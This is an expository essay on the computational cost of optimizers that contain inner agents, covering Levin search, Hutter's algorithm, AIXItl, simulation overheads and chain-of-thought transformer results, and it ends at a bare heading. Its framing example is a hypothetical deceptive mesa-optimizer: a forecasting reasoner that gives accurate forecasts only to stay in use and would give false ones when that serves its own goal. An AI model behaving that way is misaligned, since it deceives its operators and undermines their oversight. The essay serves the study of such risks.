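# The cost of simulating agents inside an optimizer

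## What it means for an optimizer to contain an agent, and how the cost is counted

An optimizer is a process that searches through possibilities and keeps those that score well on some objective. Evolution and a car's route planner are both examples. Some optimizers contain agents, which are processes that pursue goals. An optimizer may search through candidate agents, run an agent as one step of a calculation, or produce a program that itself optimizes. The overhead of the inner agent is the time, memory or program length it uses that could have gone into computing an answer directly. Computer scientists have studied parts of this overhead since long before modern machine learning, and AI safety researchers now study it because a large overhead would make unplanned inner agents less likely.

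Suppose an electricity company forecasts demand with a program that an automatic search selected because it would have predicted past demand very well. Engineers later examine the program and find a reasoner with its own goal, rather than a formula linking temperature to demand. The reasoner predicts accurately because it has worked out that only accurate predictors stay in use. Under other conditions, it might serve its goal better with a false forecast. This example adapts a case from Paul Christiano's *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), which calls such a reasoner a "daemon". Christiano did not know whether the problem was real, and thought that not knowing was already a concern.

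Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied the vocabulary that most later writers use. In their terms, the company's automatic search is the base optimizer, the outer process that selects a program or sets the numbers inside a neural network. If the selected program runs an optimization process with its own objective, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being their opposite of "meta"). The term refers to the whole program, not to a part of it. A goal-directed process that runs as part of a larger computation is usually called a simulated agent. Examples are the reasoner in the forecasting program and a chess program's model of its opponent.

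Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal process. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because it does not compare options; a human designer did the optimizing beforehand. An ordinary image classifier is not an optimizer either. Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that they did not define optimizers by behaviour because two models can act identically on every training example, one by searching internally and the other by following rules of thumb, and then act differently on new cases. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes behavioural definitions for a different reason, which is that they show how well a formal model fits a system but not that the system has a goal. Only the internal definition is usable for questions of computational cost, because a table that lists the best move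 in every position of a small game plays exactly like a program that works the moves out, but the two need very different computing resources to run.

The safety worry concerns the inner agent's objective. Training rewards results, so it does not distinguish between two inner objectives that lead to the same results. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red, so "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent may use its skill at mazes to reach a red object instead of the door. If inner agents need a lot of resources, a selection process that penalizes resource use will tend to discard them in favour of something more direct, which removes some of this worry, but the penalty gives no such protection if they need few.

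### Three situations

Arguments about the overhead often slide between three different situations, and the costs are not the same in each.

An optimizer can search over many candidate agents. The computation required is roughly the number of candidates tested times the computation needed to test one, so it depends mostly on how the optimizer moves through the candidates. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) describes two extremes. With infinite computing power, one could enumerate every model that fits the data and choose the best, but this is impractical with real computers. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is practical, but it follows a single path to a single local solution and misses any agent that does not lie along that path.

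A program can also run one agent that somebody has already specified. For example, a program that sets prices might simulate a particular customer to see how that customer responds. The program doesn't have to search for the agent, so the overhead is how much slower or larger the computation becomes because it has to run another one inside it. Whether a predictor needs to simulate agents at all is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility that predicting human behaviour might require something similar to human judgment, including internal motives.

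Another case is a network that learns to search without being designed to. Designers have built search into some networks, and Hubinger and colleagues cite the example of TreeQN, a game-playing system that looks through a tree of possible futures as part of its calculation. A mesa-optimizer in the worrying sense would develop something similar through training alone. Its search would have to fit within the computation available to the network on each run, and the training process would have to be able to find it.

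The situations can nest, which explains some of the confusion. The electricity company searched over programs, the program it found was running its own search, and that search could well include a simulation of the company's engineers. A proof that one of these layers needs few resources does not establish how much the others need.

### Search and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimizers into two loose groups. A process in the first group, which Demski calls selection and most people call search, constructs candidates, evaluates each one, and outputs the best. Only the final output counts, so bad candidates do no harm except to use up time. A controller, which belongs to the second group, takes one path through the world, reacting as it goes, and each action changes what it can do next. The simplest example is a thermostat, which turns on the heat when it senses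 that the room is cold, without comparing possible outcomes.

Controllers can be far more capable than thermostats. Demski's examples include plants, which achieve complicated results in complex environments with no target written down anywhere, and guided missiles, which may track a target with a simple model of the world and still steer by explicit formulas, though Demski was not sure how real missiles work. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* adds that a controller can minimize an expected cost under some model of its surroundings without representing that model or optimizing over it, because the designer can do that mathematics beforehand.

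A chess program belongs in both groups. In a real game it is a controller, since it makes one move at a time and cannot take any back. But it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities, and Demski observes that the best known way to build very powerful controllers is to put a search inside them. A search can also contain a controller. Examining each candidate takes computation, so a good search algorithm needs a small controller to decide which one to examine next.

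The distinction matters for cost because a controller can do very little work per action, while a search must do enough work to make its comparisons worthwhile. People who disagree about whether networks will learn to search often mean different things by "search". In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) used the word for a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, and considered a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (2022) reported that people had "radically different pictures" of search. Wentworth's own picture is much wider than Vendrov's, with a general search process accepting any problem from a broad class and returning a plan that solves it.

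Planning a trip to the grocery store shows how much these differ. Wentworth's shopper notices that the calendar is tight, finds a free hour, remembers that frozen food has to go home quickly, and chooses a shop whose location fits those constraints, without imagining hundreds of complete trips and discarding the bad ones. Wentworth counts this as search. On Vendrov's usage it barely qualifies, because human problem solvers directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities where a typical algorithm evaluates millions. So a claim that search takes too much computation for a network may be right about generating and discarding candidates but have little bearing on the shopper's method. "Selection" also has a second meaning. Demski's selection happens inside the system, but *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* calls behaviour "selective" when an outside process has shaped it, as with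 antibiotic resistance in bacteria, whether or not anything inside the bacteria compares options.

### What the cost is counted in

The resources an inner search needs depend on the machine that runs it. The most permissive kind is a universal machine, a theoretical device that can run any program given to it as data. An ordinary computer is close to one, except that its memory is finite. Even a short program on a universal machine can run for a billion years if nobody stops it.

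A neural network is a large arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent trains it by repeatedly nudging the weights in the direction that reduces error on examples. A forward pass is one run of the trained network from input to output, and it takes an amount of computation that is fixed in advance. The transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, is a stack of layers, and information moves only upward through them. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, usually with one forward pass per piece. Its chain of thought is text it writes before its answer and can use as working memory.

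On any of these machines, four quantities do most of the accounting:

- **Running time** is the total number of elementary operations.
- **Description length** is the number of bits needed to write the program down in some fixed language.
- **Memory** is the space that intermediate results occupy. When a machine does many things at once, the corresponding limit is its width, the amount it can handle side by side.
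- **Serial depth** is the number of steps that must come one after another, however much the machine does in parallel.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A warehouse holds 30 crates with fixed weights in whole kilograms. Each morning a driver gives a weight limit between 1 and 1,000 kilograms, and a program must name the heaviest load within that limit. Each crate is either on the van or off it, so there are 2³⁰ possible loads, a little over a billion. The program could try them all, or it could look up the answer in a list of the best load for each of the 1,000 limits, at 30 bits per entry. The program lengths below, apart from the list, are rough guesses.

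| Method | Description length | Work each morning | Memory while running | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try every load, one at a time | about 2,000 bits | a billion loads | under 200 bits | a billion steps |
| Try every load, all at once | about 2,000 bits | a billion loads | about 32 billion bits | about 35 rounds |
| Look up the answer | about 30,000 bits | one lookup | almost none | one step |
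| Build up reachable totals, crate by crate | about 2,500 bits | 30,000 updates | about 30,000 bits | about 30 rounds |

Trying every load is the shortest method to describe, and the list is fifteen times as long. But trying every load takes far more running time. Testing all the loads in parallel reduces the serial depth but requires far more memory. A selection process that penalized only description length would therefore choose the search, while one that penalized only running time would choose the list. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized the same about learned programs, suggesting that a penalty on description length should favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time should work against them.

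The last row is included because overhead always depends on the alternative used for comparison. The method in that row records which totals are reachable with the first crate, then with the first two, and so on, storing one load for each total. It is almost as short as the brute-force program and does tens of thousands of times less work. Vendrov and Wentworth might disagree about whether it counts as search. Either way, an estimate that assumes inner search tries every load would overstate the overhead enormously.

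It also matters when the computation happens. The program can fill in the list in a single pass through all billion loads, putting each load straight into the slot for its total. That takes about as much computation as one morning of brute-force search, so the list saves work from the second morning on. Machine learning has a more flexible version of this approach in the amortized policy, a direct mapping from situation to action that developers train to reproduce the results of a search. Hubinger and colleagues noted that developers of many models spend vastly more computation on training than on running them, which makes it sensible to do most of the optimizing in advance. The approach fails if situations hardly ever repeat. If the crates change every day and can weigh anywhere from 1 to 127 kilograms, there are about 10⁶³ possible lists of weights to prepare for. No table could hold that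 many answers, so the program has to do some of the computation each morning.

Trained networks add a complication because nearly all their computing resources are fixed. For example, Vendrov describes a network limited to 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Trying every load at once would fit within the 50 steps but exceed the limits on arithmetic and memory. Any capacity the network uses for search is also unavailable for a better direct policy.

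Even the saving in description length may shrink inside a transformer. A program on a universal machine can define a routine for judging candidates once and call it a million times. *Searching for Search* (Conjecture, 2022) points out that a transformer's layers do not share weights, so a routine needed at several successive stages has to be learned separately for each. The search that took 2,000 bits in the table could take many more in a transformer. Chain of thought relaxes part of this constraint because the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back, and apply the same layers to it again. Each piece of text it writes requires another forward pass.

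## Proofs about searching over every possible program

The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length, but in 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a way to search through all of them that takes only a constant factor longer than the fastest program that solves the problem. The factor does not grow with the size of the problem, though it may be large. The search covers every agent that anyone could write as a program, so the same factor applies to finding an agent by trying everything.

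### Levin search

*Universal Search* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the idea with the example of finding a factor of a large number. The procedure lists all programs and gives the first half of the computing time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, until one of them prints a factor. If the tenth program is the fastest, the procedure takes at most 2¹⁰ times as long as that program would alone.

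Levin search hands out the shares by length, so a program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time. These fractions must not add up to more than one. They don't if the programming language ensures that no program is the beginning of another, a fact called the Kraft inequality. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out a version for an ordinary computer, which can only do one thing at a time:

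1. Start with a budget of T = 2 steps.
2. Run every program of up to log₂ T bits, one after another, each for T × 2⁻ˡ steps, and check whatever it outputs.
3. If an output is correct, stop. Otherwise double T and start again.

By the Kraft inequality, a round with budget T takes at most T steps. Each budget is double the last, so all the rounds together take less than twice the final budget. Suppose the best program has l bits and needs t steps, including the time to check its answer. It finishes once its share of the budget, T × 2⁻ˡ, reaches t, which happens when T = 2ˡ × t. The search therefore takes less than 2ˡ⁺¹ × t steps.

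For a 3-bit program that needs 4 steps, the share reaches 4 when the budget is 32. The budgets up to that point total 62, just under the bound of 64. If the program needed 5 steps, it would need a budget of 64, and the total would be 126, above the bound of 80. So the restarting version can exceed the bound by a factor of up to two. A version that pauses programs instead of restarting them avoids this problem, and *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives its bound as 2ˡ × t.

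Levin search needs a checker, a procedure that recognizes a correct answer, because most of the programs it runs will print nonsense. Factoring is ideal because a single division settles whether an answer is right. A slow check slows the whole search, which has to repeat it many times. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two large tables of numbers, for which he knew of no check much faster than doing the multiplication. The electricity company in the earlier example had only a limited checker, which could compare a program's forecasts with past demand but not with next winter's. Levin search accepts any program whose answer passes the check, so it would accept a reasoner with its own goal as readily as a formula.

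Even for a program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of ordinary text, the factor is 2¹⁰¹, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. A machine that executes 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need about 80,000 years for each step the program takes.

A search that penalizes long running times can still strongly favor programs that themselves search. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues point out in *Frontier Search* that Levin search treats one extra bit of program length as equivalent to a doubling of running time. In the warehouse example, the brute-force program, which tries every load, is about 500 bits shorter than the one that builds up totals crate by crate, and slower by only about 15 doublings. Levin search would therefore reach the brute-force program sooner by a factor of about 2⁴⁸⁵.

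The candidates also include other universal searches, which Hutter uses to compare a crude universal search with a better one. The crude search eventually runs the better one as one of its own programs, so it is slower by at most a fixed factor. That factor depends on the length of the better search's code, not on the problem.

### Searching with a learned guide

Length is a poor indicator of which programs are worth running. Solomonoff (1985), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, replaced it with a probability distribution that can reflect anything a solver has learned. Solomonoff imagined a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but a different price and chance of winning. To spend the least on average before winning, a gambler should take the bets in decreasing order of probability divided by price. For candidate programs, running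 time takes the place of price. If the distribution gives the right program probability p, the search takes less than 2t/p steps (again ignoring the possible overshoot). Levin's bound is the case where p is 2⁻ˡ.

Suppose a learned guide gives the 100-bit program a probability of 2⁻²⁰. The factor drops to 2²¹, about two million. If the program takes a million steps, a laptop that executes a billion steps a second will find it in about 35 minutes. The guide has supplied 80 bits of information about where to look. It got that information from training, and the bound doesn't include the computation used for training.

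In *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to puzzles, with a trained neural network as the guide. Each candidate is a sequence of moves, and the network assigns each move a probability. Their Levin tree search examines sequences in increasing order of length divided by probability. They proved that it reaches a solution after examining at most d/π sequences, where d is the number of moves in the solution and π is the probability that the network gives it. For a puzzle with two options at each turn and a single solution of 50 moves, the bound is about 6 × 10¹⁶ sequences if the network gives both options equal probability, and about 9,700 if it gives the right move a 90% chance each time.

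Both parts of the ratio matter. Orseau and colleagues describe a tree in which a search guided by probability alone follows one endless branch and never reaches a solution. On 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, their search was competitive with a leading general-purpose planner. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) adds a lower bound fairly close to the upper one, so a poor guide does make this search slow. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the same method with a language model's intermediate "thoughts" as the moves.

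A guide can also improve as the search goes on. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a system that first learned to print any number of ones followed by the same number of twos, which took about a third of a day on a personal computer. Within a few more days it found a general program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and solved it for up to 30 disks, which takes more than a billion moves. Schmidhuber had given the system some instructions designed for the puzzle. On the way, the system found a piece of code that temporarily changed the probabilities of the instructions after it, which made the search about 1,000 times faster. This is a real but tiny case of a search over programs finding a program that changes how the search proceeds.

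### Searching for proofs

Hutter's algorithm reduces the multiplier to 5 by moving the rest of the cost elsewhere. It starts from an exact specification of the problem, such as a program that is correct but slow. It then looks for a mathematical proof that some other program always gives the same output and never exceeds a stated time limit. The proof takes over the job of the checker. Three processes share the machine:

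- One tenth of the time goes to listing all possible proofs. When a proof shows that a program is correct and has a certain time limit, the program and its limit go on a list.
- Another tenth goes to calculating what each of those limits comes to for the input at hand.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest limit so far, in attempts of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. Each new attempt uses the best program then available.

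The factor of 5 comes from the last process. The successful attempt may be up to twice as long as necessary, and the earlier attempts together take about as long as the successful one, which makes a factor of 4. Dividing by 80% gives 5.

The full bound is 5 × t, plus a large multiple of the time needed to calculate the limit, plus a fixed setup time. The large multiple is exponential in the length of the program and its time limit. The setup time is exponential in the length of the proof and accounts for most of the constant. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about as long as a short sentence, it is more than 10³⁰² steps. Schmidhuber comments that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ "do not even make sense within this universe". He also reports that Hutter could later bring the factor of 5 as close to 1 as desired.

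In principle, the setup time matters less as problems grow. The setup also happens only once, because the algorithm can keep its list of proven programs for the next input. Filling in the warehouse's list of best loads in advance saves work in the same way, but here the first answer would take longer than a human lifetime.

Hutter's algorithm handles more kinds of problem than Levin search because it does not need a quick way to check answers, but it ignores every program that lacks the required proof. Computational Complexity notes that a good method for factoring could exist without a proof of correctness or speed. Hutter's algorithm would miss such a method, though Levin search would find it. Trained neural networks rarely come with such proofs, so the restriction excludes most of what machine learning produces.

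One corollary applies to inner search. Wrapping Hutter's algorithm around the shortest program that provably meets the specification, however slow that program is, adds only a fixed number of bits. On large enough inputs, the result runs within a factor of about 5 of the fastest program that has a proof of correctness and an easily calculated time limit. So if short code and speed on very large inputs are the only criteria, a program that searches for other programs while it runs is close to the best possible. On inputs of any realistic size, the setup time makes it impractical.

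### Searching over agents

An agent usually has to act before anyone can tell whether the action was right, so a program that checks answers doesn't help. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, defined an ideal agent, now usually called AIXI, that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that in general no computation can even converge on its choices, contrary to a claim in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

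AIXItl is Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI. The user sets a maximum length l for the candidate agents and a maximum time t for each decision. In every round, each candidate outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A program could get its action chosen by inflating its estimate, so AIXItl admits only programs for which it has found a proof, up to some maximum length, that they never overestimate their expected reward.

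Each decision takes time of order 2ˡ × t. If l is 100 bits, AIXItl may run up to about 10³⁰ agents for every action. Levin search stops once it finds an answer, but AIXItl reruns all its candidates in every round because a different one may be best each time. The search for proofs is a separate setup step that takes time exponential in the maximum proof length. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that this step typically takes much longer than all the decisions in any reasonable lifetime, because a proof about a program is usually far longer than the program.

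The same work lists other weaknesses. An agent that acts well but cannot justify its estimates will lose to a worse agent that can justify its own. An agent may also have to continue a plan that a different agent began, like a chess player who takes over somebody else's game halfway through.

AIXItl's own code is very short. Its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits the user sets, so doubling the permitted length of the agents adds about one bit. A program on a universal machine can therefore simulate an enormous number of agents with almost no overhead in description length, because nearly all the overhead is in running time.

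### Why a better search will not remove the constant

Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, showed that unless P = NP, no universal search can reduce the slowdown from 2ˡ to a polynomial in the program's length l, such as l³. If P = NP, a computer could quickly find a solution to any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

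The argument uses logical formulas, where the task is to find values for the variables that make the formula true. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but no known method finds one quickly for every formula. For any formula that has a solution, there is a program with that solution written into its code. The program prints the solution when given that formula and does a slow exhaustive search when given any other. It is only about as long as the formula, and it runs fast on that formula. A universal search with a polynomial slowdown would have to be nearly as fast on it. Since this holds for every formula that has a solution, the search would solve all of them quickly, which implies P = NP.

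The converse also holds, because if P = NP then a fast search of this kind exists. The same argument applies to Hutter's algorithm. The program with the built-in answer has a short proof of correctness, so P = NP would also follow if the extra terms in Hutter's bound were polynomial in the lengths of the program and its proof.

Trevisan's result does not rule out slowdowns between polynomial and exponential, or guides that work well on particular kinds of problem, because it only excludes a speedup for every program at once. Gradient descent avoids the difficulty because it does not guarantee such a speedup.

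### How much training data can help

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, ask how much a guide can gain from training data. They treat a language model's chain of thought as one of many paths the model might take, each with some probability. They define a path's "proper time" as its length divided by its probability. Suppose a program must find a 40-bit password. It could try all 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or guess 10 bits at random and try all 2³⁰ ways to fill in the rest. Each attempt at the second approach takes about a thousandth of the time but succeeds only about once in a thousand tries, so the proper time is the same for both.

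A solution with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits to specify in the most efficient code based on the model's probabilities. If training raises the probability to 2⁻²⁰, the code needs only 20 bits, and the search becomes 2⁸⁰ times faster. Achille and Soatto call the 80-bit difference the information that the data shares with the solution. They prove that the logarithm of the speed-up equals this shared information, which, as they acknowledge, follows from simple algebra once one accepts proper time as the right measure. To define the best speed-up that any training could achieve, they replace the model's code with the shortest possible program for the solution. The shared information is then the number of bits by which the data shortens that program. No general procedure can calculate that number, and the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will extract the information from the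 data.

It also assumes that the solver can verify answers, a restriction that Achille and Soatto themselves describe as narrow. The solver must divide its time among many partial solutions, much as Levin search does, because sampling one complete attempt after another can take infinitely long on average, as they show. The comparison holds the solution path fixed, so it does not count any gain from finding a shorter one, and it leaves out the computation needed for training.

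The speed-up is limited by how complex the source of the data is. If the training data and the new task come independently from a process that takes K bits to describe, the data can never supply more than about K bits of help, so a simple world offers less to learn. Achille and Soatto argue that human writing has no such fixed limit, because the information shared between two stretches of text seems to keep growing with their length. By their formula, doubling the length of the solutions more than doubles the training data needed to get close to the best speed-up.

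Achille and Soatto also warn that a system with no penalty on time doesn't need to learn from data, because it can try everything until the checker approves something. In chess, an exhaustive search of all possible games would find the best move without any training. If an untrained search would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps and the limit is 2⁷⁰, the system must learn at least 30 bits, but if the limit rises to 2¹⁰⁰, it doesn't need to learn anything. They call such a system a "savant" and suggest that very large models with generous time limits could drift towards this state, though they offer a theoretical curve and not an experiment. To counter this, they propose subtracting a penalty for time from the reward during training.

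## Proofs about running one program inside another

Searching through every program for an agent takes an astronomical amount of time. Given the agent's code, running it inside a larger program takes only slightly longer than running it alone. No general method can get the agent's answer much faster than running the agent.

### Interpreting a program

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which has a fixed table of rules and one or more endless tapes divided into squares. At each step it reads and rewrites one square on each tape, then moves each tape by at most one square. A universal Turing machine imitates another machine by taking its rule table as data and looking up the rule for each step, a method programmers call interpreting.

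The lookup takes a fixed amount of time per step. Simulation is harder when the simulated machine has more tapes than the universal one, which must then store several tapes on one. A simulator with one tape may need about t² steps to imitate t steps. Hennie and Stearns (1966) showed in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* that a second tape reduces this to about t log t.

Hennie and Stearns's simulator gives each simulated tape its own track along one long tape and keeps the squares that the simulated machine is reading lined up in a "home column". When the simulated machine moves one of its tapes, the simulator must slide the contents of that track. If the simulated machine runs for t steps, sliding everything could take t steps for each move. Hennie and Stearns therefore divided the tape on each side of the home column into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on, with spare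 room in each. Most moves disturb only the small areas near the middle. Rearranging an area of 2ⁱ columns takes time proportional to 2ⁱ, but the simulator can then make roughly 2ⁱ more moves before it must rearrange that area again. Each size of area adds about t steps over the whole run, and there are about log t sizes. Simulating a million steps therefore takes about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, leaving aside a constant factor that depends on the simulated machine but not on its input.

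The logarithmic slowdown comes from having to move along a tape. On an idealized computer that can jump straight to any place in memory, an interpreter slows a program down only by a constant factor.

### Building the program instead

An interpreter's lookups add work at every step. The physicist David Deutsch pointed out that a machine able to construct other machines can avoid this by building the machine it is meant to imitate, passing it the input, and letting it run. The construction adds work only once, however long the run.

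Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, turned this argument into a theorem. A computer u is additively efficient if, for every other computer i in some collection, there is a program p and a constant c such that

cost of u on p and x ≤ cost of i on x + c, for every input x.

The constant may depend on i but not on x. If building a program takes a million steps and running it takes a trillion, the overhead is one part in a million. If running it takes only ten steps, building it takes up nearly all of the total time.

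Dewey's example is a Turing machine based on a small universal machine by Marvin Minsky, with 21 extra states and one extra symbol. On this machine, the five-character program y1yA0 is a constructor. It reads a coded description of another program, writes that program further along the tape, erases itself and the description, and leaves the machine in its starting state at the first symbol of the new program, with the input unchanged to the right. The machine then runs as if the new program had been there from the beginning, so the rest of the run takes no extra steps. Dewey required the description to use only two of the machine's five symbols, because otherwise a "constructor" could leave the description where it was.

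This example compares programs on one machine, so it does not show that the machine is as fast as different hardware would be. For that, Dewey argued informally that a future general-purpose factory could build any computer humans could ever build, and then feed it the input. Dewey noted that no present-day computer is flexible enough to be additively efficient in this wider sense. Some measures of resource use also break the theorem's conditions. If the measure is memory multiplied by the time it is in use, a long input adds to the total while it waits for construction to finish.

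Ordinary software does something similar whenever a computer copies a program into memory and runs it. An optimizer that uses an agent as one step also needs to regain control afterwards, which Dewey's self-erasing constructor never does. Saving the optimizer's place and returning to it adds a small, fixed amount of time to each call, and a timer that stops an agent after too long adds a little more. Most of the time is therefore spent on the agent's own computation.

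### Predicting a program without running it

An outer program might try to save that time too, by predicting what the agent will do without running it. The time hierarchy theorem limits how much time this can save. Its proof uses a diagonal argument, which takes any given predictor and constructs a program whose behavior it predicts incorrectly.

Suppose a predictor P takes the text of any program and predicts whether that program would output "yes" or "no" when given its own text as input. Suppose also that P is always right about programs that finish within t steps, where t may grow with the length of the text, and that P itself needs far fewer than t steps. A program D can then run P on whatever text it receives and output the opposite. D takes barely longer than P, so it finishes within t steps and P has to be right about it. But when D receives its own text, it outputs the opposite of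 what P predicts for D, so P is wrong and no such predictor can exist. Storing the right answer for D inside P would not help, because the same construction would produce a new program that the altered predictor gets wrong.

Textbooks usually present the time hierarchy theorem as a fact about problems, that a computer can solve more of them with more time. A universal machine can run a program for t steps and reverse its answer in about t log t steps, but no machine can do this in much less than t. Hennie and Stearns used their faster simulation to show that if a time limit U grows faster than T log T, some function is computable within U but not within T. For example, a computer can solve some problems in n³ steps but not in n², where n is the length of the input.

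Multiplying a Turing machine's time limit by a constant doesn't change what it can compute, because a larger alphabet lets it pack several tape squares into one and do several steps at once. Neil Jones showed that constant factors do matter in a simple programming language. Ben-Amram and Jones (1999) worked out the programming details and proved that multiplying the running time by 232 lets programs solve more decision problems (problems with a yes-or-no answer). Such a factor comes from the work of interpreting a program while counting its steps. Ben-Amram later proved that for many time limits, any fixed percentage increase is enough.

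These are all worst-case results. They rule out a shortcut that works for every program, but a particular program may be very easy to predict. For example, a program that counts to a trillion and then prints "yes" takes a trillion steps to run, but anybody who reads its code can predict the output at once. In the warehouse example, the method that builds up totals crate by crate predicts the output of the brute-force search perfectly, with about 30,000 times less work. Program D is hard for P to predict because it contains a copy of P. An agent could be in a similar position if it knew how somebody was predicting it and had a reason to do the opposite, as in rock-paper-scissors, but most agents are not built around their predictors. How much computation a model needs to predict a person therefore has to be measured.

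While the electricity company's reasoner gives accurate forecasts to stay in use, a formula that links temperature to demand can predict its output without simulating any reasoning. Once the reasoner has a motive to give a false forecast, the formula no longer predicts its output. A substitute that takes less compute to run may match an agent in all the usual situations and still differ from it in the ones that matter most for safety.

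### Programs inside a chain of thought

A single forward pass allows only a fixed number of serial steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. With an unlimited chain of thought, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. It writes the machine's state as tokens (pieces of text) at each step, then reads them to work out the next one.

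How many tokens this takes depends on the type of transformer. One line of work keeps the model's size and the number of bits in each weight fixed. In the first construction of this kind, from 2025, the recent text acts as a queue that the model must cycle through to reach a distant symbol. If the simulated machine uses s squares of memory, each step can take about s tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) replaces the single queue with many queues of increasing size and keeps the symbols needed soonest in the small ones. The large queues rarely need rearranging, as in the scheme of Hennie and Stearns. The overhead per step falls from about s to a constant times sᶜ, where c shrinks as the model gains layers and attention heads (the parts that look up earlier tokens). For a two-tape machine and 6,000 heads across all layers, c is 1/500, so sᶜ is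 at most 2 for any memory up to 2⁵⁰⁰ squares.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) analyses a model that limits how much information can pass between parts of the text. In this model, simulating t steps of a machine takes at most about t × max(n, s) tokens, where n is the length of the input. If the machine is allowed two reading heads, the bound for deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros falls from about n³ tokens to n².

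*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) studies transformers closer to those that developers train, with standard attention and rounded numbers. These transformers need only about one token per Turing machine step, but their depth and width must grow with the logarithm of t. If the model can periodically replace its notes with a summary, the text it must keep in context grows with the machine's memory use rather than its running time. Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure for Sudoku. With summaries, the models reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed once the text became too long. Brösamle and Eckstein warn that a transformer may be unable to learn a computation that its architecture can express.

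All four of these bounds count Turing machine steps, so they understate the slowdown relative to a real computer. A real computer can fetch any item from memory in one step, but a Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach it. A program that takes t steps on a real computer can therefore take about t² on a Turing machine, and a chain of thought that copies the Turing machine has the same slowdown. For example, ignoring constant factors, a real computer can sort a million items in about 20 million steps, while a one-tape Turing machine needs at least about 50 billion.

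*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) removed this quadratic overhead by simulating the computer directly. The chain of thought is a log of everything the program writes to memory. Each entry consists of a marker, the address in binary and the new value in binary. To read from memory, the model uses attention to find the most recent entry with the right address. For example, if address 3 held 5 and later 7, the model carries out an instruction to add one by finding the 7 and appending an entry that records 8 at address 3, leaving the old entries in place. It also appends an entry for the program's current position, which it uses to find the next instruction.

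| Construction | What it simulates | Tokens for t steps | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier fixed-size model (2025) | Turing machine | about t × s | a fixed number of bits |
| Li and Wang | Turing machine | about t × sᶜ | more heads or layers for a smaller c |
| *Reasoning about Reasoning* | Turing machine | about t × max(n, s) | limited information flow |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Turing machine | about t | depth and width that grow with log t |
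| Li and colleagues | ordinary computer | about t log t, or t log² t with multiplication | one of three modified transformers |

The logarithm in the last row is the number of bits in a memory address or value. A longer run can use more addresses, so the addresses need more bits. Simple instructions such as addition and comparison fit into one pass of the log, but the simulation has to break each multiplication or division into about log t smaller steps, which produces the second logarithm.

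Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With a fixed set of possible tokens, writing a w-bit number takes a number of tokens proportional to w. Any chain of thought that records one full-length value per step therefore needs about t log t tokens, which matches their construction exactly when the program does not multiply or divide.

The proofs cover three kinds of modified transformer. The first has a width that grows with the length of the run and attention that always selects the latest match. The second passes vectors from one step to the next alongside the text. The third adds a recurrent layer, which carries a running state from token to token. It is still unknown whether a standard transformer of fixed width can do the same, and the proofs do not show that training would find any of these solutions.

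### A trillion-step program

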